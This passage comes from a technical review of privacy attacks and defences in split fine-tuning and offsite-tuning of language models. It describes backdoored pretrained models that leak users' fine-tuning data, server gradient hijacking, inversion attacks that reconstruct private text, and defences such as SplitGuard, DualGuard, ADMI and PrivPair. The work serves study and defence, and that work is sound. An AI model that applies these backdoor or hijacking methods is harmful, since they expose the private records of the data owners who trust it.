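It also requires more access, because the model owner needs the tuned weights to recover text. The model owner would not normally get them if the data owner trains alone and keeps the result. In offsite-tuning, however, the data owner returns trained layers that the model owner designed, which gives a dishonest model owner the kind of access the attack needs. Feng and Tramèr did not test that arrangement, and they left LoRA for future work.

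A backdoor can still reveal membership to a model owner who can only prompt the fine-tuned model. Feng and Tramèr describe one that shows with certainty whether a chosen record was in the training data. In another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) made membership attacks more precise by tampering with pretrained models, including models that generate text.

These attacks affect how much a data owner can rely on differential privacy, which gives more protection when its parameter ε is smaller. At ε = 8, an observer's odds that a record was in the data can change by a factor of roughly *e*⁸, or almost 3,000. Developers often accept such loose limits because they expect the actual leakage to be much smaller. In experiments on image models with a backdoor, Feng and Tramèr measured leakage close to the limit, so the guarantee held but left little safety margin.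 Zhang and colleagues' extraction attack failed even at ε = 100, but that does not make ε = 100 safe with weights from an untrusted source.

### False gradients in split fine-tuning

In split fine-tuning, a dishonest model owner can interfere at every step, because the data owner updates its head with gradients and cannot see what objective they were computed from.

*Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) exploits this with a feature-space hijacking attack. The server uses public data to train its own encoder, which turns images into activations, and a decoder, which turns activations back into images. It then ignores the agreed task and sends gradients that push the data owner's head to produce activations like the encoder's. Once the activations are similar enough, the decoder can reconstruct the private images from them. Because the server steers the head towards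 a function it already knows, it avoids having to estimate how the head has changed, which an honest-but-curious server must do.

The attack accurately reconstructed handwritten characters, clothing and faces after roughly one to three thousand training steps. Giving the data owner more layers slowed the attack but made little difference to the final result. The server needed public images of the same general kind as the data owner's, but they didn't have to match closely. Using a public collection of celebrity photographs, it reconstructed the faces of infants, although the collection contained none. A variant of the attack inferred gender from photographs with over 90% accuracy.

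Shabbir and colleagues still described feature-space hijacking as a prominent attack in 2025. But Pasquini and colleagues tested it only on images, with networks much smaller than today's language models. A model owner may also have little reason to hijack the fine-tuning of a language model, because the owner can often recover most of the text without cheating.

Hijacking becomes more useful to the server when the data owner adds a defence. Pasquini and colleagues found that the server could overcome one such defence, a training penalty, by making its false objective 25 times stronger.

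A data owner could prevent hijacking by freezing its head, because the returned gradients could not then change the head's weights. However, the model owner would then know those weights exactly, which makes it easier for an honest-but-curious model owner to reconstruct the data.

### Whether damage to the training reveals the attack

Tampering may not make the model noticeably worse, so the data owner can't rely on poor performance to detect it. Zhang and colleagues' backdoored models scored within about one percentage point of the originals on a test of general knowledge, and slightly better on a test of following instructions. The model owner had finished tampering before the data owner began, so the backdoor did not compete with the fine-tuning.

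The reply works better against Feng and Tramèr's traps, which reduced accuracy and could ruin the whole model if one failed to switch off. Feng and Tramèr point out that a model owner could hide the loss of accuracy by starting with a more capable model.

Hijacking abandons the agreed task, but the data owner may see nothing wrong with the results. It cannot test the complete model without the server's help. As Pasquini and colleagues explain, the server can train a second, legitimate model on the same activations and send that model's output to the data owner's tail. The loss then falls as expected while the head learns something else.

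The gradients are a better place to look. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *SplitGuard*, have the data owner occasionally use random labels. If the server is training on the real task, these batches should produce gradients that are larger and point in a different direction:

θ(*F*, *R*) > θ(*R*₁, *R*₂) and *d*(*F*, *R*) > *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂)

Here *F* is the set of gradients from batches with random labels, *R* is the set from normal batches, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are random halves of *R*. θ is the angle between two sets, and *d* is the difference in their average size. A hijacking server's objective ignores the labels, so its gradients show no such contrast between *F* and *R*. The data owner discards the updates from the random-label batches, so the model's accuracy stays about the same.

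In *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023), the data owner first trains a complete network on about 1% of its data to learn what gradients from honest training look like. It then stops the joint training if most of the server's recent gradients are outliers.

Both methods detected every ordinary hijacking attack in tests on four image datasets. The table shows how often they wrongly accused an honest server, and how much of the first pass through the data they needed to detect an attack. The SplitGuard figures are for its most cautious decision rule.

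| Dataset | SplitGuard: false alarms | SplitGuard: detection point | SplitOut: false alarms | SplitOut: detection point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0% | 55% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0% | 55% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Objects in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 2% | 70% | 2% | 1.3% |
| Objects in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 11% | 65% | 14% | 1.3% |

Early detection matters because the reconstructions improve as the attack continues. SplitGuard can also give a result sooner, but its fastest rule wrongly flagged an honest server as an attacker in 90% of runs on the hardest dataset. When the server mixed the false objective with the real one, SplitOut still detected at least 98% of attacks.

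The reply therefore holds for split learning if the data owner examines the gradients and the attack resembles known ones. Erdoğan and colleagues acknowledge that SplitOut may miss new types of attack and attacks that begin after a period of honest training.

It would also be hard to use with a proprietary language model, because the data owner doesn't have the hidden layers. A smaller substitute network worked in their image tests, but it needed much more training data to keep false alarms low. With a language model, training even a substitute could use much of the computing power that split fine-tuning is supposed to save the data owner. SplitGuard avoids this extra computation, but neither group tested its detector on language models.

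### What a data owner can check

**Provenance.** A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums for their models, which would expose altered copies uploaded by someone else. Checksums don't help if the original developer added the backdoor. A data owner that receives weights privately could still ask whether other customers received the same file, and keep the checksum as evidence in case of a dispute. It should also review any code supplied with the weights, because such code can leak fine-tuning data too, according to *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

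A canary is an invented record that the data owner mixes in with the real ones. After training, the data owner can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the canaries with those it assigns to similar records left out of the training data. If the canaries' probabilities are clearly higher, the model has memorised the canaries and has probably memorised real records too. The data owner doesn't need to know the trigger to run this test.

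The data owner can also search the model's answers for canaries once the model is in use. If an attack recovers 20% of all records and canaries are as easy to extract as the rest, the chance that at least one of ten canaries appears is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Canaries are much less useful against traps that capture only a few records. If 50 traps capture 50 of 5,000 records, the chance that those include any of ten canaries is only about 10%, so finding no canaries doesn't prove that the weights are safe.

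The attack by Zhang and colleagues fails if the model owner cannot send prompts to the tuned model. A hospital that lets only its own staff use the model is therefore much safer than a company that offers it as a public chatbot. Limiting the number of prompts would help a public service, because the practical attack collected 2,000 answers for each first word it tried, but a model owner could spread its prompts over many accounts. The data owner could also block answers that closely match its training requests.

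Restricting access to the finished model does not work in offsite-tuning, because the model owner holds it and can query it without limit. Protection then depends on how the data owner trained the layers before returning them.

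## Noise and training penalties that protect the data

A data owner can limit what the model owner learns by changing the numbers it sends. It can add random noise to activations, gradients or returned weights, or add a penalty to the training loss that is meant to reduce how much these numbers reveal about the text. Both methods require much less computation than encryption, but they can make the finished model worse. Some kinds of noise come with a mathematical privacy guarantee, which the penalties lack.

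### What differential privacy guarantees

To define differential privacy precisely, let *M* be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a training run with added noise, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record. *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

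The term δ is a small allowance for results that break the limit. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain patient's letter is in a hospital's training data. Leaving δ aside, seeing the result can raise that estimate to at most 2.7% if ε is 1, 17% if ε is 3, and 97% if ε is 8. The limit holds whatever attack the observer uses and whatever it knows about the other records.

For example, if the hospital publishes the number of its letters that mention HIV, one letter can change the count by at most 1. To hide that change, the hospital adds a random number *z* whose probability falls off in proportion to *e*^(−ε|*z*|). A shift of 1 then changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most *e*^ε, so readers can't easily tell whether the true count was 100 or 101. Repeated releases weaken the guarantee. If the hospital publishes the count ten times with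 fresh noise and an ε of 1 each time, the total ε is 10.

### Three places to add noise

The best-known method for training, DP-SGD, adds noise to the gradients of the weights. In each step, the training program calculates a separate gradient for every record, shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit *C*, and averages them with noise:

*g* = (1/*b*) × [clip(*g*₁) + clip(*g*₂) + … + clip(*g*_b) + noise]

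One record can move the sum by at most *C*, and the noise is large enough to hide a shift of that size. DP-SGD therefore protects records against anyone who sees the finished model or the weight updates. In offsite-tuning, this includes the model owner, as long as the data owner adds the noise before returning the trained layers. The guarantee applies to each record, so for a patient with five letters in the data it can be as weak as 5ε.

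In split fine-tuning, DP-SGD hides nothing from the model owner, who has already received activations for every record. The data owner can instead limit the size of the activations and add noise before sending them, as in a 2023 method called DP-Forward. The guarantee is that the model owner should receive similar numbers whichever of two texts the data owner fed into the head. This is harder to achieve than DP-SGD's guarantee because DP-SGD combines each gradient with the others in its batch, while here the noise must obscure each text's activations separately and still leave them useful to the next layer.

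A third method adds noise to the embedding of each token, and some versions then replace the noisy vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary. It gives a weaker guarantee called distance-based privacy, or *d*_χ-privacy:

ln(Pr[*M*(*x*) = *y*] / Pr[*M*(*x*′) = *y*]) ≤ ε × *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* and *x*′ are two tokens, *y* is what the model owner sees, and *d* is the distance between the tokens' embeddings. The model owner will find it hard to tell similar words apart, but may be able to distinguish unrelated ones. If ε is 10 and "insulin" is 0.1 away from the name of another diabetes drug, seeing *y* can change the model owner's odds between the two drugs by a factor of at most 2.7. If "insulin" is 1 away from "Tuesday", the odds between those two words can change by a factor of up to 22,000. The model owner may therefore learn that a letter mentions a diabetes drug without learning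 which one, and even that could be more than the patient wants to reveal.

| Where the noise goes | What the guarantee covers | Whom it protects against | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients of the weights (DP-SGD) | One record | Users of the finished model; anyone who receives weight updates | Activations sent during split fine-tuning |
| Activations | One text | A model owner who reads the activations | Labels, through the gradients |
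| Word embeddings | One token, less strictly for distant tokens | A model owner who reads the activations | The general meaning of each token; labels, through the gradients |

An ε of 8 means something different in each row, because it refers to a record, a text, or a token and a unit of distance. Papers also rescale ε. The BiSR researchers tested embedding noise with values from 0.1 to 0.4, but they had divided ε by the length of the vectors. LLaMA2 has 4,096 numbers per vector, so 0.4 means an ε of about 1,640. For activation noise they divided ε by a size limit of 2,000, so their strictest setting, 4, means an ε of 8,000. Values this large give almost no formal guarantee, so any protection has to come from the practical effect of the noise. Liu and colleagues, who developed PrivTune, consider different kinds of ε hard to compare directly, so they compare the models' usefulness at equal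 attack success rates.

### Attackers who train on noisy activations

An inversion model can learn to handle noise, just as a model can during fine-tuning. The model owner only has to add the kind of noise the data owner uses to the inversion model's training data, and doesn't need to know how much the data owner adds. BiSR's noise-adaptive variant trains several inversion models on different amounts of noise, then trains a small network to weight their outputs.

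When the noise was on the activations, the BiSR attack also switched from the output of the sixth layer, where the data owner's part ended, to that of the ninth. The body learns to filter out noise during training, so the activations are cleaner a few layers further in, on the model owner's machine.

The table shows results for LLaMA2-chat-7B on everyday practical questions. Attack scores are ROUGE-L on the 100-point scale, and a higher perplexity means a worse model.

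| Noise, with the rescaled ε | Perplexity | Ordinary inversion model | Noise-adaptive inversion model | Noise-adaptive, with gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, 0.4 | 32 | 75 | 81 | 86 |
| Embeddings, 0.2 | 48 | 50 | 73 | 82 |
| Embeddings, 0.1 | 139 | 28 | 52 | 72 |
| Activations, 7 | 32 | 32 | 55 | 76 |
| Activations, 5 | 68 | 15 | 40 | 65 |
| Activations, 4 | 269 | 8 | 27 | 56 |

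At the middle setting for activation noise, an attacker who adapted and used the gradients scored 65. A test with only the ordinary inversion model would have given a score of 15 and made the defence look strong. At the strictest settings, the model was useless and the best attack still scored 56 or more.

Gradient matching still works despite the noise because the model owner knows exactly which noisy vectors enter the tail, and the data owner still calculates the loss against the true labels. Noise weakens activation matching, BiSR's other refinement, much more. With the heaviest embedding noise, adding activation matching lowered the attack's score from 72 to 42.

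*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* gives a different reason why noise on activations fails. The model owner can feed the body's output into its own copy of the tail and read off the predicted tokens, as PIDI does for answers. Fine-tuning tries to improve these predictions, so noise strong enough to spoil them also spoils the training. In a test on mental-health dialogues with Llama 3.2 3B, this method scored 65 on ROUGE-1 without a defence, 33 with activation noise and 19 with embedding noise. The scores rose as training continued. TAG, the older attack that uses gradients, scored at least 99 with or without either kind of noise.

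Noise on the gradients has the opposite weakness. *DualGuard* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested each kind of noise against five attacks, using three small models and four datasets. For gradient noise, it adapted DP-SGD to the gradients that the data owner sends to the model owner. The table shows averages calculated from its results, again in ROUGE-L. "Best attack" means the most successful of the five in each case.

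| Noise on | Inversion model | Gradient matching (TAG) | Best attack | Loss in task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83 | 86 | 90 | – |
| Activations | 17 | 81 | 83 | 13 |
| Word embeddings | 43 | 75 | 76 | 18 |
| Gradients | 84 | 1 | 86 | 3.5 |

Each kind of noise seems to help against one attack but hardly at all against the strongest one. A fair evaluation would therefore tell the attacker exactly how the defence works, let it retrain its tools on defended activations, and report its best result from either direction. It would also measure the model's accuracy at the same noise level, since any defence can stop an attack by making the model useless.

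### Noise with a chosen direction

PrivTune tries to get more protection out of the same amount of noise by choosing its direction. The data owner holds the embedding layer and the first few transformer layers, which stay frozen, and the model owner holds the rest. For each token, the data owner calculates a shift that makes its vector look less like its nearest neighbours and more like tokens several steps away, where each step leads from one neighbour to the next. The shift minimises

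(average similarity to near neighbours) − (average similarity to distant neighbours) − λ × (squared distance from the centre of its class)

The last term spreads out texts that share a label, so that an attacker finds it harder to infer attributes from clusters. Two constraints keep the shifted vector near the original and within the normal range of the model's vectors. The data owner then draws random noise centred on this shift, with a size that depends on how much the token seems to matter for the task. (Important tokens are supposed to receive less noise, but the formula as printed gives them more.)

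Liu and colleagues tested PrivTune with Llama 3 on classifying film reviews. Without noise, attacks that reconstruct the input succeeded 83% of the time, and the model's accuracy was 96.3%. At an ε of 40, attack success fell to 41% and accuracy to 93.5%. With the stronger protection of an ε of 10, attack success fell to 8% and accuracy to 89.8%, a loss of 6.5 percentage points from the model without noise. On the smaller model RoBERTa, reducing attack success to 10% lowered accuracy by 3.3%. In a test on blog posts, PrivTune kept accuracy about four points higher than ordinary distance-based noise did, with slightly less leakage.

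The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the disguise. Liu and colleagues assume that the model owner knows the weights of the data owner's layers but not the method of disguise. Now that the method is public, a model owner could disguise its own auxiliary text in the same way and train an inversion model on it.

The formal guarantee is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues argue that PrivTune keeps distance-based privacy because its noise has the right general shape. But the size of the noise varies from token to token, so a large disturbance is far more likely for some tokens than for others. The ratio between these probabilities grows without limit as the disturbance gets larger, whereas distance-based privacy requires a fixed limit on this ratio for each pair of tokens.

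PrivTune's noise also doesn't protect the labels. The model owner sends the model's output to the data owner, who returns the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. With the standard loss, the gradient for each possible token is its predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. Only the correct token has a negative gradient, so the model owner can identify it. This matters most when the task is to write answers.

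### Penalties on what the activations reveal

A penalty works during training instead of changing each message afterwards. NoPeek, an early method, adds the distance correlation between the embeddings *e* and the activations *a*₁ to the loss:

loss = task loss + λ × dCor(*e*, *a*₁)

To calculate it, the data owner compares the distance between the embeddings of every pair of examples in a batch with the distance between their activations. The correlation is high if pairs with distant embeddings also tend to have distant activations. It ranges from 0, for unrelated quantities, to 1.

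NoPeek has done poorly on language models. In *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, it lowered Ministral 3 14B's accuracy at sorting banking requests from 77% to 73%, while the BiSR attack still scored 89 on ROUGE-1. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell to zero and BiSR scored 97.

Other penalties limit mutual information. A common version puts a small network between the head and the body. For each number it passes on, the network produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and draws a random value from that distribution. The penalty is

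½ Σ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The penalty is zero if every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, because the body then receives pure noise whatever the text was. A number with a μ of 3 and a σ of 0.1 carries a clear signal and adds about 6.3 to the penalty. Each detail the model passes on during training raises the penalty, so the model should keep the details that help with the task and drop the rest.

The average penalty is an upper limit on the mutual information between the text and the activations, and Gu and colleagues prove that an attacker who sees only activations cannot learn more than this limit allows. The limit protects the text only if it is very small. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most ln 50,000, or about 10.8 units of information. If each of 4,096 activation values contributes just 0.003, the total is about 12, which is too high to rule out identifying the token.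 Because the limit is an average, it could be low overall while a few rare names leak in full. It also does not cover the gradients. In practice, the evidence that these penalties work comes from failed attacks, not from a guarantee.

Gu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VFLAIR-LLM*, compared nine defences against five attacks. To rank them, they combine the attack's success *A* with the task performance *P* in one score:

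score = 1 / (1 + √(½*A*² + ½(*P* − *P*₀)²))

*P*₀ is the performance without a defence. A perfect defence scores 1. The table gives the best score for each method applied to both the head and the tail of BERT.

| Defence | Film reviews (SST-2) | Grammatical sentences (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial training | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Noise | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Sending only the largest values | 0.70 | 0.70 |

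In adversarial training, the data owner trains a mock attacker alongside the model and penalises the model when the attacker succeeds. Every setting of the mutual-information penalty ranked above every setting of the other methods. The benchmark's version of BiSR trains on noisy activations, so the results for noise are more realistic than most.

The ranking is for short classification tasks on a small, old model. Learned defences also generally did better than noise in separate tests of larger models on writing, maths and code, though those tests covered only attacks on the activations. Replacing words with similar ones worked fairly well for film reviews but badly for writing, maths and code, where the details of the input matter. Gu and colleagues also found that keeping more layers in the head improved the balance between privacy and performance, especially for noise.

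The score weights a lost point of accuracy and an extra point of attack success equally, which a hospital might not accept. It also doesn't correct for guessing. An attacker who guesses between two equally common labels is right half the time, so even a defence that hid the labels completely would score only about 0.74 against label attacks.

### Moving the head and tail away from their original weights

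DualGuard attacks the premise that fine-tuning leaves the head and tail close to their original weights. Before split fine-tuning starts, the data owner connects the head to the tail through a small three-layer network, leaving out the body, and trains this short model on its private text. Nothing leaves its machine during this warm-up. The loss has three parts:

task loss + λ₁ / (loss of an inversion model) + λ₂ / (loss of the original tail)

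The inversion model and the original tail stand in for the attacker's tools. If the original tail predicts the text well, with a loss of 0.5, the fraction 1/0.5 adds 2λ₂ to the training loss. If the tail's loss rises to 10, the fraction adds only 0.1λ₂. Training therefore moves the head and tail to weights that make the attacker's tools fail.

The data owner then freezes the head and begins normal split fine-tuning, with a second penalty on the original tail's success. In one test with Qwen2 1.5B, an attacker who fed the body's output into the original tail scored 1 on ROUGE-L after the warm-up. During fine-tuning, the score stayed near zero with the second penalty but rose to 80 without it, because the body pulled the tail back towards its old weights.

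Averaged over the same models and datasets as in the noise comparison, the best of the five attacks scored 17 against DualGuard, and the task score fell by 2.4 points. That is far better than any of the three kinds of noise. The highest single attack score was 33. However, the attackers in these comparisons kept using the original weights, which is the case DualGuard is designed for. A model owner who knows the method could run the same warm-up on public text, perhaps many times, and train an inversion model on the resulting heads. The protection would also disappear if the data owner returned its trained layers, as happens when several data owners average theirs.

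DualGuard gave much less protection when Gu and colleagues tested it on larger models with PIDI, their attack on the finished model. The table shows BLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Qwen 2.5 7B on questions about company filings. The task score is METEOR, which compares the model's answers with reference answers.

| Defence | Task score | Prompts recovered | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
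| None | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Activation noise | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| DualGuard | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| ADMI | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

DualGuard left the answers as exposed as they were with no defence. Gu and colleagues think the large body pulls the tail back despite the penalty. Different models and penalty weights may also explain part of the gap between the two studies. Liu and colleagues had already noticed that the second penalty is sensitive to its weight. On GPT-2, raising the weight from 0 to 4 cut the gradient attack's score from 99 to 19, but the score rose again at larger weights. A data owner can't assume that settings that protect the data with one model will also protect it with another.

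ADMI, the successor by Gu and colleagues, changes the warm-up to train the head and tail with the real body, so they learn to work with it, but without sending gradients to the model owner. A small side network on the data owner's machine connects the head to the tail and carries the gradients between them. In full training, ADMI adds a mutual-information penalty on the activations and retains a penalty that keeps the tail away from its original weights. It caps the second penalty's gradient at a tenth of the task's gradient so that the penalty doesn't overwhelm the task.

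In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, PIDI's average score against ADMI was below 0.08. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B on general instructions, where PIDI still recovered the answers with a score of 0.49. The score for recovering names and other specific items from medical questions fell from 0.77 to 0.06, about the level of random guessing. The task score fell from 0.22 to 0.16 for Llama 3.2 3B on general instructions but rose slightly for Llama 3 8B. The finished model produced text 18% to 25% more slowly, and training took 27% to 57% longer.

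These attacks took place after training and used no gradients, and their inversion models had learned from the original head, not from one with ADMI's defences. The warm-up may also be a weak point, because the data owner sends the head's activations to the body before the mutual-information network is in place. At the first step, the head still has the weights the model owner knows, so a curious model owner could attack the first batches. DualGuard avoids this by leaving out the body, and an ADMI user could avoid it by warming up on public text.

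### Disguising the activations and restoring them afterwards

Noise and mutual-information penalties face the same conflict, because the vectors that the model owner receives must hide the text and also be good input for the rest of the model. PrivPair, the defence proposed in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, separates the two jobs. The data owner trains two small networks that never leave its machine. The first disguises the activations before they go to the body. The second takes the body's output and a record of how the first network changed the activations, and tries to restore what the body would have produced without the disguise:

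disguised *a*₁′ = *a*₁ + *h*₁(*a*₁)

restored *a*₂ ≈ *a*₂′ + *h*₂(*a*₂′, *a*₁′ − *a*₁)

where *a*₂′ = body(*a*₁′). The data owner trains the pair on public text. The loss for the first network rewards it if the original tail makes different predictions from the disguised vectors, and if the body's outputs with and without the disguise have a different structure. It also includes the second network's error, so the first network can't choose a disguise that nobody can undo.

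The body stays frozen during fine-tuning because it would otherwise adapt to disguised input and work badly without the disguise. The head and tail train as if the two networks did nothing. The data owner can therefore discard both networks at the end, and the remaining model works without them on the model owner's server.

The tests used three datasets and four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Without a defence, BiSR scored between 95 and 100 on ROUGE-1. Against PrivPair it scored between 0 and 27, and the other attacks scored 5 or less. PrivPair lowered accuracy on the two classification tasks by at most 4.5 percentage points, and raised it slightly in one case. Activation noise lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at sorting banking requests by 18 points, and BiSR still scored 97. Training took about 40% longer with PrivPair, mostly because the two networks had to be trained first.

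The attacker in these tests knew the weights of the head and tail after every step, but its inversion model had been trained only on undisguised activations. The justification is that retraining would require pairs of known texts and disguised activations, which the model owner can't make without the first network.

The design seems to supply such pairs. To train its two networks, the data owner runs public text through the model with and without the disguise. The body is on the model owner's server, so the model owner receives both versions of the activations. It can decode the undisguised version with an ordinary inversion model, or look up the text if it knows which public dataset the data owner used. The data owner briefly repeats this training at regular intervals to keep the networks up to date, which would give the model owner new pairs for the current disguise. An inversion model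 trained on these pairs would be a much harder test.

PrivPair also returns the trained head and tail to the model owner, and its developers leave the defense against attacks on those weights to secure aggregation and differential privacy. Secure aggregation gives no protection when there is only one data owner, so that owner would also need DP-SGD. PrivPair's accuracy figures do not include the loss in accuracy that DP-SGD would cause.

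## What the data owner learns from the layers and emulators it is given

In split fine-tuning and offsite-tuning, the data owner has every weight in the layers it is given. With LLaMA2, it gets four of the 32 transformer layers in the 2-28-2 split and 11 in the default split for the BiSR tests.

In offsite-tuning, the data owner also receives the emulator, which the model owner makes from the layers it wants to keep secret. The emulator can hide the number of layers but not their design, although the survey *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* describes it as concealing the model's complete structure. How the model owner builds the emulator determines whether the data owner also gets the secret weights or a useful substitute for the whole model.

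### How the model owner builds an emulator

Xiao and colleagues leave out layers at regular intervals. If the middle section has *m* layers and the emulator keeps *k* of them, the emulator consists of the layers numbered

⌊*j*(*m* − 1)/(*k* − 1)⌋ for *j* = 0, 1, …, *k* − 1

where the brackets mean rounding down and the numbering starts at 0. This always keeps the first and last layers of the middle section. OPT-1.3B has 24 layers, and the first two and last two form the adapter. To reduce the other 20 to eight, the model owner keeps layers 3, 5, 8, 11, 13, 16, 19 and 22 of the full model.

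The shortened model works badly at first because each layer receives vectors it did not learn to handle. For example, layer 5 now receives the output of layer 3 instead of layer 4. The model owner can repair some of the damage by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. It passes ordinary text through the first adapter layers to get vectors *x*, and trains the emulator *E*\* to minimise

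average of ‖*E*\*(*x*) − *E*(*x*)‖²

where *E* is the real middle section. Xiao and colleagues distilled their emulators for GPT2-XL and OPT-1.3B on one thirtieth of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They did not have the computing power to do the same for models with about 7 billion weights, so those emulators consist of original layers only.

Xiao and colleagues also tried pruning, which sets some weights to zero, and quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision. These methods produced emulators that performed almost as well as the full model. They preferred dropping layers because it left a clear difference in performance between the emulator and the full model.

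### The conditions an emulator has to meet

To judge an emulator, Xiao and colleagues compare four models on the data owner's task: the full model before any tuning, the emulator with the adapter that the data owner has trained on it, the full model with that adapter put back, and the full model after ordinary fine-tuning. They call the score of the full model with the returned adapter its plug-in performance, and they require three things of it:

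- It is better than the untuned full model's score. Otherwise there is no point in tuning.
- It is better than the tuned emulator's score. Otherwise the data owner could be content with the emulator.
- It is close to the score after ordinary fine-tuning. Otherwise the data owner pays too much for its privacy.

Only the comparison with the tuned emulator concerns the model owner's secret. The table shows accuracy in percent for OPT-1.3B with a distilled emulator. The average covers eight question-answering tasks, including the four listed.

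| Task | Full model, untuned | Tuned emulator | Plug-in | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary science with common sense (OpenBookQA) | 23.4 | 24.8 | 29.0 | 31.4 |
| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 84.4 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Factual questions from web searches (WebQuestions) | 4.6 | 24.3 | 26.2 | 31.2 |
| Reading comprehension (RACE) | 34.2 | 38.6 | 38.9 | 37.0 |
| Average of eight tasks | 42.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 49.9 |

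On average, the emulator meets all three conditions. Xiao and colleagues conclude that offsite-tuning preserves the privacy of the proprietary model because the data owner's copy performs worse than the original. This assumes that the difference is large enough to matter, that the data owner can't reduce it, and that a copy that performs badly reveals little about the original.

### How much worse the emulator is

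On OpenBookQA, the tuned emulator gains only 1.4 percentage points over the untuned full model, while the plug-in model gains 5.6, so a data owner with this task has a good reason to return the adapter. But on SciQ, the tuned emulator is 7.8 points better than the untuned full model and only 0.7 points worse than the plug-in model. A data owner that wanted to answer science exam questions could keep the emulator and run it on its own machines without ever paying for the full model.

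The difference was even smaller for the two image models that Xiao and colleagues tested, at less than one percentage point on all six datasets. They attribute this to the tasks being too easy to separate large models from small ones. The same emulator can therefore be a poor substitute on one task and a good one on another, and the model owner may not know the data owner's task in advance.

Distillation makes this problem worse, because the more closely the emulator resembles the hidden layers, the better it works on its own. On Wikipedia text, distilling the OPT-1.3B emulator lowered the plug-in model's perplexity from 14.6 to 13.2, but lowered the tuned emulator's more, from 18.4 to 15.5. For GPT2-XL, the gap between the two perplexities shrank from 10.8 to 2.7.

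None of these comparisons shows how much the data owner gained from the model owner's work, because Xiao and colleagues did not test a free public model of the emulator's size. Even a high-scoring emulator would be worth little if such a model scored just as high after training on the data owner's examples.

The scores also apply only if the data owner trains just the adapter, as the protocol requires. A data owner that decides to keep the emulator can train all of the layers, add new ones, or use more text.

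### A weak emulator can contain most of the weights

If the model owner makes the emulator only by dropping layers, the layers that remain are exact copies of the originals. The data owner would then hold half of OPT-1.3B's transformer layers, or about 600 million of their 1.2 billion weights.

Results for the larger models show that performance is a poor guide to how much of the model the data owner holds. The scores are averages over the same eight tasks, calculated from Xiao and colleagues' results.

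| Model | Original layers handed over | Full model, untuned | Tuned emulator | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 22 of 32 (69%) | 48.4 | 35.6 | 53.0 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 16 of 30 (53%) | 46.0 | 42.0 | 52.1 |

The OPT-6.7B emulator is very safe by the performance test, because even after tuning it is 13 points worse than the untuned full model. But the data owner has more than two-thirds of the model's layers, with their weights unchanged. The emulator performs badly because the other layers are missing, and the data owner may be able to fill those gaps.

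*LLEOT* (Zhong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has since separated parameter privacy, which means that the data owner doesn't learn the weights, from capability privacy, which means that it doesn't get a model that is useful on its own. Requiring the plug-in model to beat the tuned emulator tests only capability privacy. An emulator can pass this test even if it contains most of the original weights. It could also fail after distillation had changed every weight, if it still imitated the original model very well.

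Distillation might therefore improve parameter privacy but harm capability privacy. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the emulator starts from the original layers and a short training run may not change them much. With or without distillation, the data owner receives exact copies of the adapter layers.

### Choosing what to compress

Later methods are meant to produce emulators that perform worse on their own but are better for training the adapter. *CRaSh*, a method from 2023, builds an emulator without any training. It groups similar layers, removes some, and fills the gaps by repeating layers that remain.

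Yao, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleOT*, estimate how much each layer matters. They repeatedly replace half of the model's layers with small networks called harmonisers and measure how well each combination predicts ordinary text. A combination *j* with a loss of *L*ⱼ earns the reward

*r*ⱼ = *e*^(−*L*ⱼ) − average of *e*^(−*L*) over the combinations tried

If three combinations have losses of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6, their rewards are 0.032, −0.003 and −0.029. These rewards raise the importance of the original layers in the best combination and lower it for those in the worst. Meanwhile, the harmonisers learn to replace the omitted layers.

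ScaleOT uses the most important layers as the adapter. By default, it replaces a quarter of the model's layers, chosen from the less important ones, with harmonisers. In the remaining emulator layers, it simplifies the attention part, which moves information between tokens, by keeping only the strongest components of each weight matrix. It leaves the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, unchanged. Yao and colleagues found that simplifying attention worsened the tuned emulator much faster than the plug-in model, while simplifying the feed-forward part worsened both quickly.

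The same group's next method, which Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe in *GradOT*, starts from a formal objective. Compression should change the gradients that reach the adapter as little as possible, and raise the emulator's loss as much as possible. For a change δ to a layer's weights, GradOT calculates

score = ‖*H*δ‖₁ − λ(*g* · δ)

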